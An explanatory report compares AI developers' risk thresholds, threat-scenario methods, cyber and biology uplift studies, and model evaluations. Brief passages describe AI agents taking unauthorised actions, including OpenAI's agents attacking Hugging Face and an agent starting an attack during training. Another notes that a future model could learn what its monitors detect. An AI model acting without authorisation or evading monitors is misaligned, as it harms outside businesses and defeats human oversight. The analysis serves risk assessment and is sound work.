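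The ban on hints mattered because the condition includes the words "without human intervention". If an expert had pointed Astra towards a promising part of the browser, OpenAI would have had weaker evidence that Astra met this part of the condition.

The terms "many" and "hardened" are harder to apply. Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models, reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

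Irregular's results count against the designation if "hardened" means fully hardened in Irregular's sense, but OpenAI's own tests support it if the word includes an up-to-date public browser. OpenAI took the more cautious reading. In its summary, it refers to "many well-protected systems" and to working without "a person guiding each step", which is a little looser than the formal condition. The designation seems reasonable to me as a safety decision, but a company under pressure to release a later model could use the same undefined words to reach the opposite conclusion.

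OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold does not specify an attacker, so its safeguards have to deal with more than criminals. OpenAI says severe harm could come from malicious people using Astra or from Astra taking unauthorised actions itself. If OpenAI had written the threshold only around a criminal group, identity checks and filters on users' requests might have seemed sufficient, but they would do little about an agent that starts an attack during its own training. The attack on Hugging Face had recently shown that OpenAI's agents could harm an outside business, although Astra was not involved.

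Because of the designation, OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned the safeguards could also block legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

The threshold's effect on the pace of development is harder to determine, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes a wider slowdown to both Astra and the Hugging Face incident. The slowdown included a two-week pause in some training, and OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers, a substantial overhead for a safeguard that outsiders cannot easily inspect.

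Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, because the company's models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest thresholds.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the line between known and novel weapons

Anthropic now has separate capability thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. In 2026 it found that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Under these definitions, a model could become much better at helping people make a known weapon and still remain below CB-2.

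Companies have good reason to treat new weapons as a separate danger, because doctors may have no test or treatment for them. But known agents can also kill many people, and the line between new and known agents is not always clear. In one of Meta's scenarios, well-resourced experts upgrade a lower-impact agent until it matches an existing high-impact one. A company that separates only novel from non-novel weapons has to decide how to classify the upgraded agent. Meta groups this scenario with the production of known high-impact agents and has a separate outcome for new agents with significant new capabilities.

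OpenAI's thresholds depend on both the novelty of the threat and the skill of the actor. High covers a model that helps a novice create a known threat, while Critical covers one that helps an expert create a new threat. A model that helps an experienced team produce a known agent, but is too hard for a novice to use, might reach neither threshold. This gap may be small, since models that can advise experts can usually help novices too. Meta nevertheless has a specific scenario for an experienced team.

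OpenAI rated Astra High, but not Critical, for biological and chemical capability, a result similar to Anthropic's for Opus 5.5. OpenAI relied on four proxy tasks to look for signs that the model could help design something new. In one, Astra predicted how small changes to a well-studied human protein would affect its function and scored 0.40, below the provisional threshold of 0.60.

OpenAI argues that a low score is informative because this task is more limited than designing something new. That is plausible, but OpenAI based the cutoff on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that setting it was difficult. The result is evidence that Astra was below Critical, but the exact distance from the threshold is not very meaningful.

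The High result depended partly on how OpenAI counted refusals. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. This method is cautious because a model may be able to answer a question it refuses. With refusals counted this way, Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests for High.

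OpenAI prioritises biological tests because it expects biological attacks to be more severe than chemical ones, and it uses the results to assess chemical weapons risks as well. The evidence therefore fits an epidemic scenario better than one about poisonous gas in a railway station, even though the same threshold covers both.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues compared twelve company frameworks with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They judged each framework on 65 weighted criteria and supplied quotations and reasons for each judgement. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment from the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, so there are already known ways to fix many of the weaknesses.

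The study scores risk modelling as part of risk identification, a category that also covers the search for known and unknown risks. The median score for the category was 16%, and combining the best existing commitments would give a score of 47%. Most companies scored near zero on unknown risks because they concentrated on familiar types of risk and had no defined process for finding others.

The median score for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, was 17%. Even the best existing commitments combined would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state a risk tolerance in terms of probability and harm, then use a risk model to show that their safeguards keep the risk below it. By this standard, Meta's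 80% and 40% refusal figures are only part of the argument needed to show that its safeguards are sufficient.

The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it says. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement and records whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. The comparison sets a high standard because nuclear and aviation companies have had decades to develop their methods. The ratings date from December 2025, before Meta added its named decision-makers and change log, so they do not describe its current framework.

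### How much of a risk model to publish

Outsiders cannot check a company's argument about acceptable risk without seeing some of the risk model behind it. Meta publishes the names of its outcomes and short descriptions of its scenarios, but withholds the full steps, tasks and required abilities while it considers how to balance transparency and security.

There are strong reasons to keep the detailed steps of a biological attack secret, and NIST also suggested sharing them only with a limited group. There are also strong reasons to withhold the zero-days that Astra found, but only for a limited time. OpenAI withheld the product names because some systems might not yet be fixed, so it could publish more later. The reasons for secrecy are weaker for Meta's large-scale scam scenario, since professional scammers already know most of the steps. They are less clear for loss-of-control scenarios,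 which may involve no human attacker, but a future model trained on the published text could learn what its monitors are designed to detect.

A company could reveal much of its reasoning without giving instructions. It could publish that it expects two serious attempts at a certain type of attack each year, and that its model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. The model would then add

2 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.04

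successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years on average. An expert could challenge the number of attempts or the change in success rate, and neither figure would help anyone obtain a weapon.

Companies might object that they lack reliable numbers and that publishing guesses would make them look more certain than they are. That is a fair reason not to publish a single figure, but they could give a range and explain which assumptions affect it most. If they cannot estimate the risk even roughly, readers should know that before accepting that a safeguard has reduced the risk to "moderate".

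I think companies should publish the actor, the baseline, the estimates and their uncertainty in each threat scenario by default, and give sensitive steps only to trusted reviewers. Meta's promise to explain redactions in its preparedness reports, as far as it safely can, helps readers see where evidence is missing. But a confidential reviewer who sees only one company's scenarios may miss a threat that a rival has already included, so regulators or other reviewers would need to compare several companies' risk models.

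## How to judge whether a set of scenarios is sound and representative

A reviewer comparing several companies' risk models has to judge both the individual scenarios and the list as a whole, because a list of realistic, well-researched scenarios could still leave out the attack that would do most of the damage.

### Tests for a single scenario

Plausibility and internal consistency are among the most common criteria for a good scenario in the scenario-planning literature that Amer, Daim and Jetter (2013) surveyed in *A Review of Scenario Planning*. A threat scenario for AI should also be specific enough to test and explicit about marginal risk.

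A scenario is plausible if each step could happen given the actor's skills, money and target, even if the scenario is unlikely. The ransomware attack on a hospital is plausible because criminals have carried out such attacks. If the same small group shut down every hospital in Europe in one afternoon, the writer would have to explain how it got into thousands of different networks. For each step, a reviewer can fairly ask for a precedent, a test result or an argument that an expert could dispute. Requiring a precedent for every step would rule out anything new.

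A scenario is consistent if its parts fit together. For example, a group that can build its own undetectable malware but needs a model to write a convincing email would be unusual. Such a group may exist, but the writer should explain why it has one skill without the other.

"Criminals use AI to attack hospitals" is too vague to test. "A group with no network specialist uses a model to get from one infected computer to the patient records" can be tested by giving people with similar skills a model and a copy of a hospital network, and seeing how far they get. A detail is useful if changing it would change the test or the safeguard. Changing the hospital's name or the date of the attack would change neither, so the scenario doesn't need them.

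Many otherwise good scenarios don't establish marginal risk. The writer should state which tools the group in the scenario already has, which steps the model makes easier, and by how much.

### The hospital attack in numbers

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why a scenario's steps matter and what happens when the list is incomplete.

Suppose criminals try to attack hospitals by email 100 times a year. Each time, the chance that an employee opens the email is 0.5. If that happens, the attackers have a 0.4 chance of getting from that computer into the main network. From there they have a 0.5 chance of reaching the patient records, and then a 0.2 chance of locking them before the staff can respond.

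| Case | Calculation | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 2 |
| The model doubles the last probability | 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 4 |
| The model triples the number of attempts | 300 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 6 |
| The model does both | 300 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 12 |

The marginal risk is two extra successful attacks a year in the second case and four in the third. In the third case, no single attack becomes more likely to succeed, so a developer that tested only for that would miss the added risk.

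Doubling the chance that an employee opens the email would also give four successes, but that chance would then be 1 and could not rise further. The chance of success at the last step could still rise fivefold. Analysts therefore look for the step where attackers usually fail.

Each step's probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Suppose half of all hospitals have weak email filters and half have weak networks. If these are the same hospitals, the chance that a randomly chosen hospital has both weaknesses is 0.5. An analyst who multiplied 0.5 by 0.5 would get 0.25 and understate the risk by half.

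Now suppose the analyst left out a second route, in which criminals log in with stolen passwords. They make 50 attempts a year and succeed with a probability of 0.06, which adds

50 × 0.06 = 3

successful attacks. That is more than the original estimate of two. The true total without the model is five, so the analyst's list covers one of the two routes but only 40% of the successful attacks. More careful work on the email route would not have revealed this.

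The omission also lowers the estimate of marginal risk. If the model doubles the chance of success on both routes, it adds five attacks a year, but the analyst reports only two. A filter that stopped every deceptive email would look like a complete solution in the analysis but would leave at least three attacks a year.

Uncertainty about the inputs also compounds quickly. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 50 to 200 and the last probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the email route alone could produce between 0.5 and 8 successes a year, a range that a single estimate of two would hide.

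### Tests for a set of scenarios

Coverage was easy to calculate in the invented example because the missing route was known, but real analysts don't know what they have missed. NIST asks developers to record how they judged their coverage adequate but doesn't say how to measure it, so a reviewer has to rely on indirect checks.

One simple check is a grid of actors and harms. For the hospital, it might look like this:

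| Actor | Patients injured | Records exposed | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Ransomware delays operations | Group publishes stolen records | Hospital pays a ransom |
| Hostile state | Attack on hospitals during a war | Spies read a politician's records | No scenario |
| Employee | No scenario | Employee sells records | Employee sends false invoices |
| AI agent taking uninstructed action | Agent locks staff out of records | No scenario | No scenario |

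For each empty cell in the grid, a reviewer can ask for either a scenario or a reason it is empty. For instance, a state that needs foreign currency might well want a ransom, so that empty cell should be explained. But checking the cells won't show whether a row is missing. Before anyone worried about AI systems acting without instructions, an analyst could have filled every cell in the first three rows and thought the grid was complete.

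Filling every cell can also create duplicates. If two scenarios have the same steps and the same safeguard would stop both, the second adds little, even if one victim is a hospital and the other a school. Duplicates make a list look broader than it is, and they inflate the estimate of total risk if the analyst counts the same attacks twice.

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving Environmental Change Research with Systematic Techniques for Qualitative Scenarios*, systematically checked the stories behind a set of emissions scenarios that climate scientists had used widely. They scored how well assumptions about matters such as population, income and energy fitted together, then used a computer to score a very large number of other combinations. The four main stories varied widely in consistency, and the set underrepresented futures with very carbon-intensive development. People must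 still choose the assumptions and judge how they interact, but the method can find combinations that nobody thought to write about.

Analysts can also compare a scenario list with later incidents. Suppose a company finalizes its list in January and finds that 14 of the 20 relevant incidents recorded by December match one of its scenarios. The other six show where to add scenarios. The 70% match rate does not measure the list's true coverage, because incident records omit undetected attacks and rarely include the most severe ones.

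A third check borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many animals live in an area. Two teams write lists without talking to each other. If one team writes 12 distinct scenarios, the other writes 10 and they have 6 in common, the estimated number of scenarios is

(12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16 scenarios, which suggests that about four are missing. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to think of. Two teams of security engineers with the same training would probably find the same scenarios and miss the same ones, so the estimate of how many are missing would be too low. Little overlap between the lists is therefore a useful warning that scenarios are missing, but close agreement is weaker evidence that the lists are complete.

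Whatever the checks find, the list should end with an entry for the scenarios it leaves out, similar to Kaplan and Garrick's "other" entry. The analyst should at least name the known omissions and explain how much they might matter. A statement such as "We did not consider attacks through suppliers' software" lets a reviewer question that omission.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

Asking for specific scenarios has a cost, because people tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described the resulting error in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They called it the conjunction fallacy: people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. This is impossible, since for any events A and B

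P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event is a special case of the first, but its average estimate was higher, at 0.47% compared with 0.14%. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

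The same could happen with the hospital attack. "Criminals disrupt a hospital with ransomware" is more probable than "criminals use an AI model to imitate a supplier of heart monitors, reach the patient records and disrupt a hospital with ransomware." An official who reads only the second version might still be more worried than one who reads only the first.

Writers can keep a scenario's detail and ask experts to estimate the probability of the broad event first, then of each narrower version, so that any contradiction shows. They can also ask for counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman found that, in a question about a health survey, far fewer people judged the narrower description more common than the broader one when they had to say how many of 100 men fitted each.

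People barely notice what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% of cases to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with several major causes removed and should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but assigned only 14%. Professional mechanics were also insensitive to the missing causes. An analyst who guesses the probability of "other" in a list of threat scenarios is therefore likely to guess too low.

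Availability bias affects which scenarios people write, because people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a group of experts would probably think of a similar attack within minutes. They might take much longer to think of a criminal who quietly alters hospital records for months, because no well-known case comes to mind. The famous case still belongs on the list, but its fame is weak evidence of how often similar attacks will happen.

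The choice of experts can add to this bias. Security specialists know how attackers get through a network, but a nurse may know that the ward can work from paper for six hours and that the real danger begins when the blood laboratory goes offline. Experts can also have a stake in the result. According to Fitzsimmons's monograph for the U.S. Army War College, before 2002 each US armed service generally used its own scenarios and threat assessments to justify the capabilities it wanted. A company that writes the scenarios for its own model has a similar conflict of interest, but its incentive is to make them milder, which could let it release the model sooner.

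### Getting estimates from experts

Structured elicitation is a way to collect expert judgements without letting the most senior or talkative person decide the result. In a typical Delphi study, experts give their estimates separately, learn what the others think and then revise their estimates. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

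Asking for the range separately makes experts consider how they might be wrong. If one expert expects five successful attacks and another expects fifty, their written reasons may show that the second was counting every infected computer as an attack.

Experts who agree after discussion may still be wrong, because they may share a blind spot. Some studies therefore ask experts questions with known answers and give more weight to the judgments of those who answer well. This method is harder to apply to future AI misuse, because experts who do well on questions about past cyberattacks may not be as good at judging the misuse of models that nobody has used yet.

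### Nine cyberattack scenarios in one risk model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these methods. It uses the approach from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), to estimate how much AI adds to the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of cyberattack.

Murray and colleagues started with a grid of actors, targets and methods of attack. The actors ranged from amateurs to the best-equipped state hackers, and the targets fell into four groups. The researchers preferred combinations that had been common in the past, and removed unrealistic ones, near-duplicates and those where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list, which runs from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

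These rules are sensible for deciding where to spend effort, but they limit what the results can show. Because the researchers chose scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, a finding that AI increases risk in most of them does not show that it does so in most cyberattacks. Favouring past attacks also makes new kinds of attack less likely to be chosen. And although the researchers defined a target group for transport and emergency services, none of the nine scenarios targets that group. Hospitals belong to one of the groups they did include, but the model measures harm only in dollars, so it would not count an injured patient separately.

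For each scenario, the researchers multiplied the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the probability of success and the damage per success to get the expected yearly damage.

The scenario that Murray and colleagues document most fully involves ransomware attacks on businesses with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are groups of about ten people who use ransomware supplied by a larger criminal organisation. They get in through a flaw in a public website or device, steal data, encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom of about $100,000.

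The estimate of how many such groups exist shows how each detail narrows a scenario. Murray and colleagues began with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware organisations. They assumed that about 200 were groups of the right size, that 80 of those attacked businesses of this size, and that 32 of those both stole and encrypted data. They then applied the share of ransomware attacks that begin with a software flaw, about 29%, which left roughly ten groups. The final description applies to about ten groups instead of 700, even though a reader might find it more vivid than "ransomware affiliates".

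The main inputs for a world without significant AI use are below. Murray and colleagues thought there was a 5% chance that the true value of each was below the low figure and a 5% chance that it was above the high one.

| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
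| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining greater access rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding important systems and data | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Moving to other computers | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data to steal | 75% | 90% | 95% |

The most likely values for the six steps shown multiply to about 0.10, even though each step is at least 50% likely. With 10 groups and 200 attempts each, about 200 attacks a year would get through these six steps. Later, encrypting the victim's files succeeds about 80% of the time, and about 30% of victims pay. Those two steps alone would leave roughly 50 paid ransoms a year. The low and high figures for groups and attempts per group give a range of 75 to 20,000 attempts a year, although both figures are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

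Even the central estimate of the number of attempts involved a lot of guesswork. Murray and colleagues calculated 150 attempts a year from how much work ten people could do, 350 from past successes, and 400 from how often a group would need a payment to stay motivated, then settled on 200. The estimates of 350 and 400 depend on an assumed success rate of about 10%, so they are not independent checks on the rest of the model.

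To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), one made up of hacking puzzles and the other of real software flaws. They picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each and asked experts how each risk factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited agreed to take part. Each had about 50 questions to answer, with a workshop between two rounds of estimates. The researchers skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, since even a perfect model could improve those by less than a fifth.

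Nine experts who agreed to weeks of work may not be typical of the field. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and they disagreed more about quantities as the tasks got harder. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently by overlooking that figure, and another gave the same answer for every task. The distribution of total risk was also skewed, with a minority of very high values raising the average above the middle half of the distribution.

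Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for the ransomware scenario. For the others, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more, perhaps only because the same model played them all.

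Murray and colleagues then ran thousands of calculations with values drawn from each expert's ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). With the best models of autumn 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for phishing by amateurs. It rose further for models that could solve every task in the benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases, so a safeguard aimed only at the success rate, for example, would leave much of the added risk unaddressed.

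In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But part of the fall came from the way the researchers handled uncertainty. For quantities, they used a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

As an invented example, suppose the number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40. The mean is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10. The estimated risk drops by about a quarter, even though the most likely number of attackers is the same.

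Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They list many limitations, including the model's assumptions that attackers can get around all of an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't improve. The experts who reviewed the baseline saw a finished version, so its numbers may have anchored their judgments. A model of known attacks cannot cover entirely new ones, which the researchers say would need a different approach.

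The work is still more useful than a label such as "high risk", because a critic can change one number and see how the result changes. But the comparison between scenarios is less reliable than it looks, because human experts checked the effect of AI in detail for only one of them.

### How much evidence a scenario needs

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues raised a more basic objection to many claims about AI misuse, which is that the claims rest on incomplete assessments of marginal risk. They applied their six steps for assessing that risk to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons. Six of the studies left at least one step incomplete.

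Kapoor and colleagues argued that none of the six studies was enough, on its own, to show that open models had increased the risk to society, though they did not conclude that the studies were wrong. For example, a study might show that a model can give accurate information about a dangerous disease without checking whether the same information is already online. They also thought these gaps explained some of the disagreement about open models, because researchers who seemed to reach opposite conclusions had often examined different parts of the problem.

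For the hospital attack, this approach would require evidence about existing defences as well as about the model. Testing only how convincing the emails are would not be enough, because an email filter may catch a deceptive message whether a person or a model wrote it, and the hospital might also be able to use AI to improve the filter.

The paper dates from February 2024, and its specific verdicts depend on the models of that time. It judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because of a lack of known evidence that criminals had used open models successfully for this. It also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Anyone applying the six steps today would have to check both points again, especially since GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

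The main reply to demands for evidence is that society cannot wait for cases to accumulate when the harm is rare and severe. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.1% to 0.3%. Even at the higher rate, an attack would occur on average only about once every 333 years. Researchers could not realistically observe long enough to tell the two rates apart, and the first recorded case would already be a catastrophe.

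An earlier paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), recommends that developers assess risks more thoroughly before publishing a model's weights than they would for other models, because they cannot take the weights back. This includes assessing how people could modify the model to make misuse easier. The paper does not predict how dangerous the next generation of models will be.

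These positions conflict less than they appear to. Most of what Kapoor and colleagues ask for does not require a past attack. An analyst can describe the actor, the existing tools, the defences and the uncertainty, and test the most important step, before any attack has happened. The argument about rare harms is a good reason not to require a record of victims, but a scenario still needs a baseline.

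People still disagree about what to do when the evidence is weak. A plausible scenario and a worrying test may be enough to justify a precaution that the developer can easily reverse, such as limiting a new feature to trusted users for a month. A permanent ban on publishing a type of model needs a stronger case because it would also take away the model's benefits. But publishing the weights is permanent too, so a developer that wants to publish them should have to show more than an absence of known attacks.

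## How scenarios compare with trials, tests and recorded misuse

How much a developer learns from testing part of a scenario depends on how closely the test resembles the attack. Appendix C of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline sets out five ways a test can relate to the misuse it represents.

### What a pass or a failure can show

A close match is essentially the task an attacker would attempt, such as breaking into a real organisation's computers with its permission. A safe proxy requires the same abilities without the danger, as when a volunteer makes a harmless biological agent that resembles a dangerous one. A subtask is one step of the attack. The institute also accepts tests that require similar capabilities, and tests that experts consider clearly easier than the attack, even if they are only loosely related to it.

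The table applies these relations to the ransomware attack on a hospital. The institute states some of the inferences, and the others follow from its definitions.

| Relation | Example | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised attack on a real hospital's network | Strong evidence that it could help criminals against similar hospitals | Good evidence of low risk, if the testers tried as hard as criminals would |
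| Safe proxy | The same attack on a copy of the network with invented patients | Strong evidence, unless the copy is easier to attack | Good evidence, unless the copy is harder to attack |
| Subtask | Getting from one infected computer to the patient records | The model can help with this step, but others may still stop the attack | The model is unlikely to complete the whole attack alone |
| Similar capability | Finding faults in an ordinary office network | Some evidence, depending on how similar the tasks are | Some evidence, with the same condition |
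| Simpler task | A quiz about how networks work | Very little, because the attack may still be too hard | Strong evidence that the attack is too hard |

A simpler task is therefore useful mainly when the model fails it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model could carry out the hospital attack. A model that could do so would pass the quiz 99% of the time, and one that could not would still pass 80% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is capable of the attack rises only to

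(0.30 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.35

If it fails, the chance falls to

(0.30 × 0.01) / (0.30 × 0.01 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 0.02

Failure on a subtask is harder to interpret. The institute treats it as a strong sign that the model will do badly at the whole attack, which makes sense if the model works alone. But criminals who are already good at that step can do it themselves and use the model for the rest.

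The institute also warns that a simple early test can suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not find. In biology, models have scored better than experts on some written tests, so researchers have tried to measure how much that knowledge helps a beginner in a laboratory.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions.

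Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the model group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). If two more people in the model group had done so, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

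With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated that, at the success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. Still, it makes a very large effect from these models look unlikely.

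The same statistical model put the effect on the three core tasks together at only about 1.3, again with a wide interval. Multiplying the 1.4 across three tasks would give about 2.7 (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4), but this would be a mistake because it assumes that AI helps equally with every task. The help in the trial was uneven. It was clearest in growing cells, where 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. On assembling DNA, the model group did slightly worse, and the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials.

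In another sign of modest help, people with models got further through almost every stage of the work, even when they didn't finish. But participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model.

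### Why the trial does not settle the novice scenario

The trial is a safe proxy for some steps of the scenario in which a lone novice tries to start an epidemic. The participants' lack of skill matched the novice's quite well. But the researchers provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, which removed most of the operational barriers that NIST describes. They also simplified some tasks and kept them separate, so nobody had to complete a whole project. A real novice would probably find the whole plan much harder than the trial's tasks.

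In other respects, the trial was harder than real life. Participants could not study the tasks at home, ask anyone for help or continue after the eight weeks, all of which a determined attacker could do. The result therefore doesn't show whether models would give such a person almost no help or enough to matter.

Five beginners in the internet group completed the core tasks without any AI. A scenario therefore has the wrong baseline for marginal risk if it assumes that a novice who is given a laboratory would certainly fail at the bench work without a model.

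The trial is also limited by the age of its models. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. Companies now assess models more than a year newer, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, against their thresholds. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because people will get better at using these tools.

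*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a more recent study, from 2026, in which novices did eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, a larger effect than in the trial. The review suggests that models may help more with digital analysis than with physical work. The trial's result is consistent with this, but the two studies also used different tasks and models, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 does not measure how much harder laboratory work is.

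### The critique of the earlier evidence

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) called for this kind of experiment more than a year before the trial's results appeared. The paper reviewed the public evidence for two threat models: a language model helping someone find information and plan an attack, and specialised biological software helping someone design a more dangerous agent.

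They found four main studies of the information threat model. In the first, from 2023, small groups of students used language models to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. But no group worked with the internet alone, so the study could not show what the models had added. RAND researchers included that comparison in a study of 45 people and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. OpenAI also found no significant difference in a study of 100 participants, half of them biologists with PhDs. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not publish enough detail to tell whether chance could explain it.

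All four studies assessed information or plans, and none required anyone to make anything. Peppin and colleagues describe a much longer chain, from an intention and an idea to a living agent and its release. They want researchers to study how better information affects the later steps, and to pay more attention to specialised biological models.

They also concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet. This claim is stronger than the studies support, because a small study can easily miss a real effect, as even the later and larger trial could have. Finding "no significant uplift" in a study of 45 people is a reason to doubt confident claims of danger, but it is weak evidence that the models were safe.

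The trial supports their main argument more strongly than it supports their verdict. Models that did very well on written biology tests gave beginners only modest help in the laboratory, which is a good reason not to treat a test of knowledge as a test of the whole chain. But the trial covers only the first of the two threat models. It involved beginners and general-purpose models, so it does not show what an expert could do with software like that in Urbina's 2022 experiment.

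Both sides of this debate have commercial interests. Peppin worked for the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and advised on parts of its design but had no authority over it. The trial's registered plan and blind assessment make it harder for such interests to affect the result.

### A simulated attack on a company network

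Cybersecurity tests can get much closer to the real task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview had a higher success rate, 73%, on separate expert-level challenges that each test a specific skill. Success on subtasks can therefore overestimate success on the whole chain.

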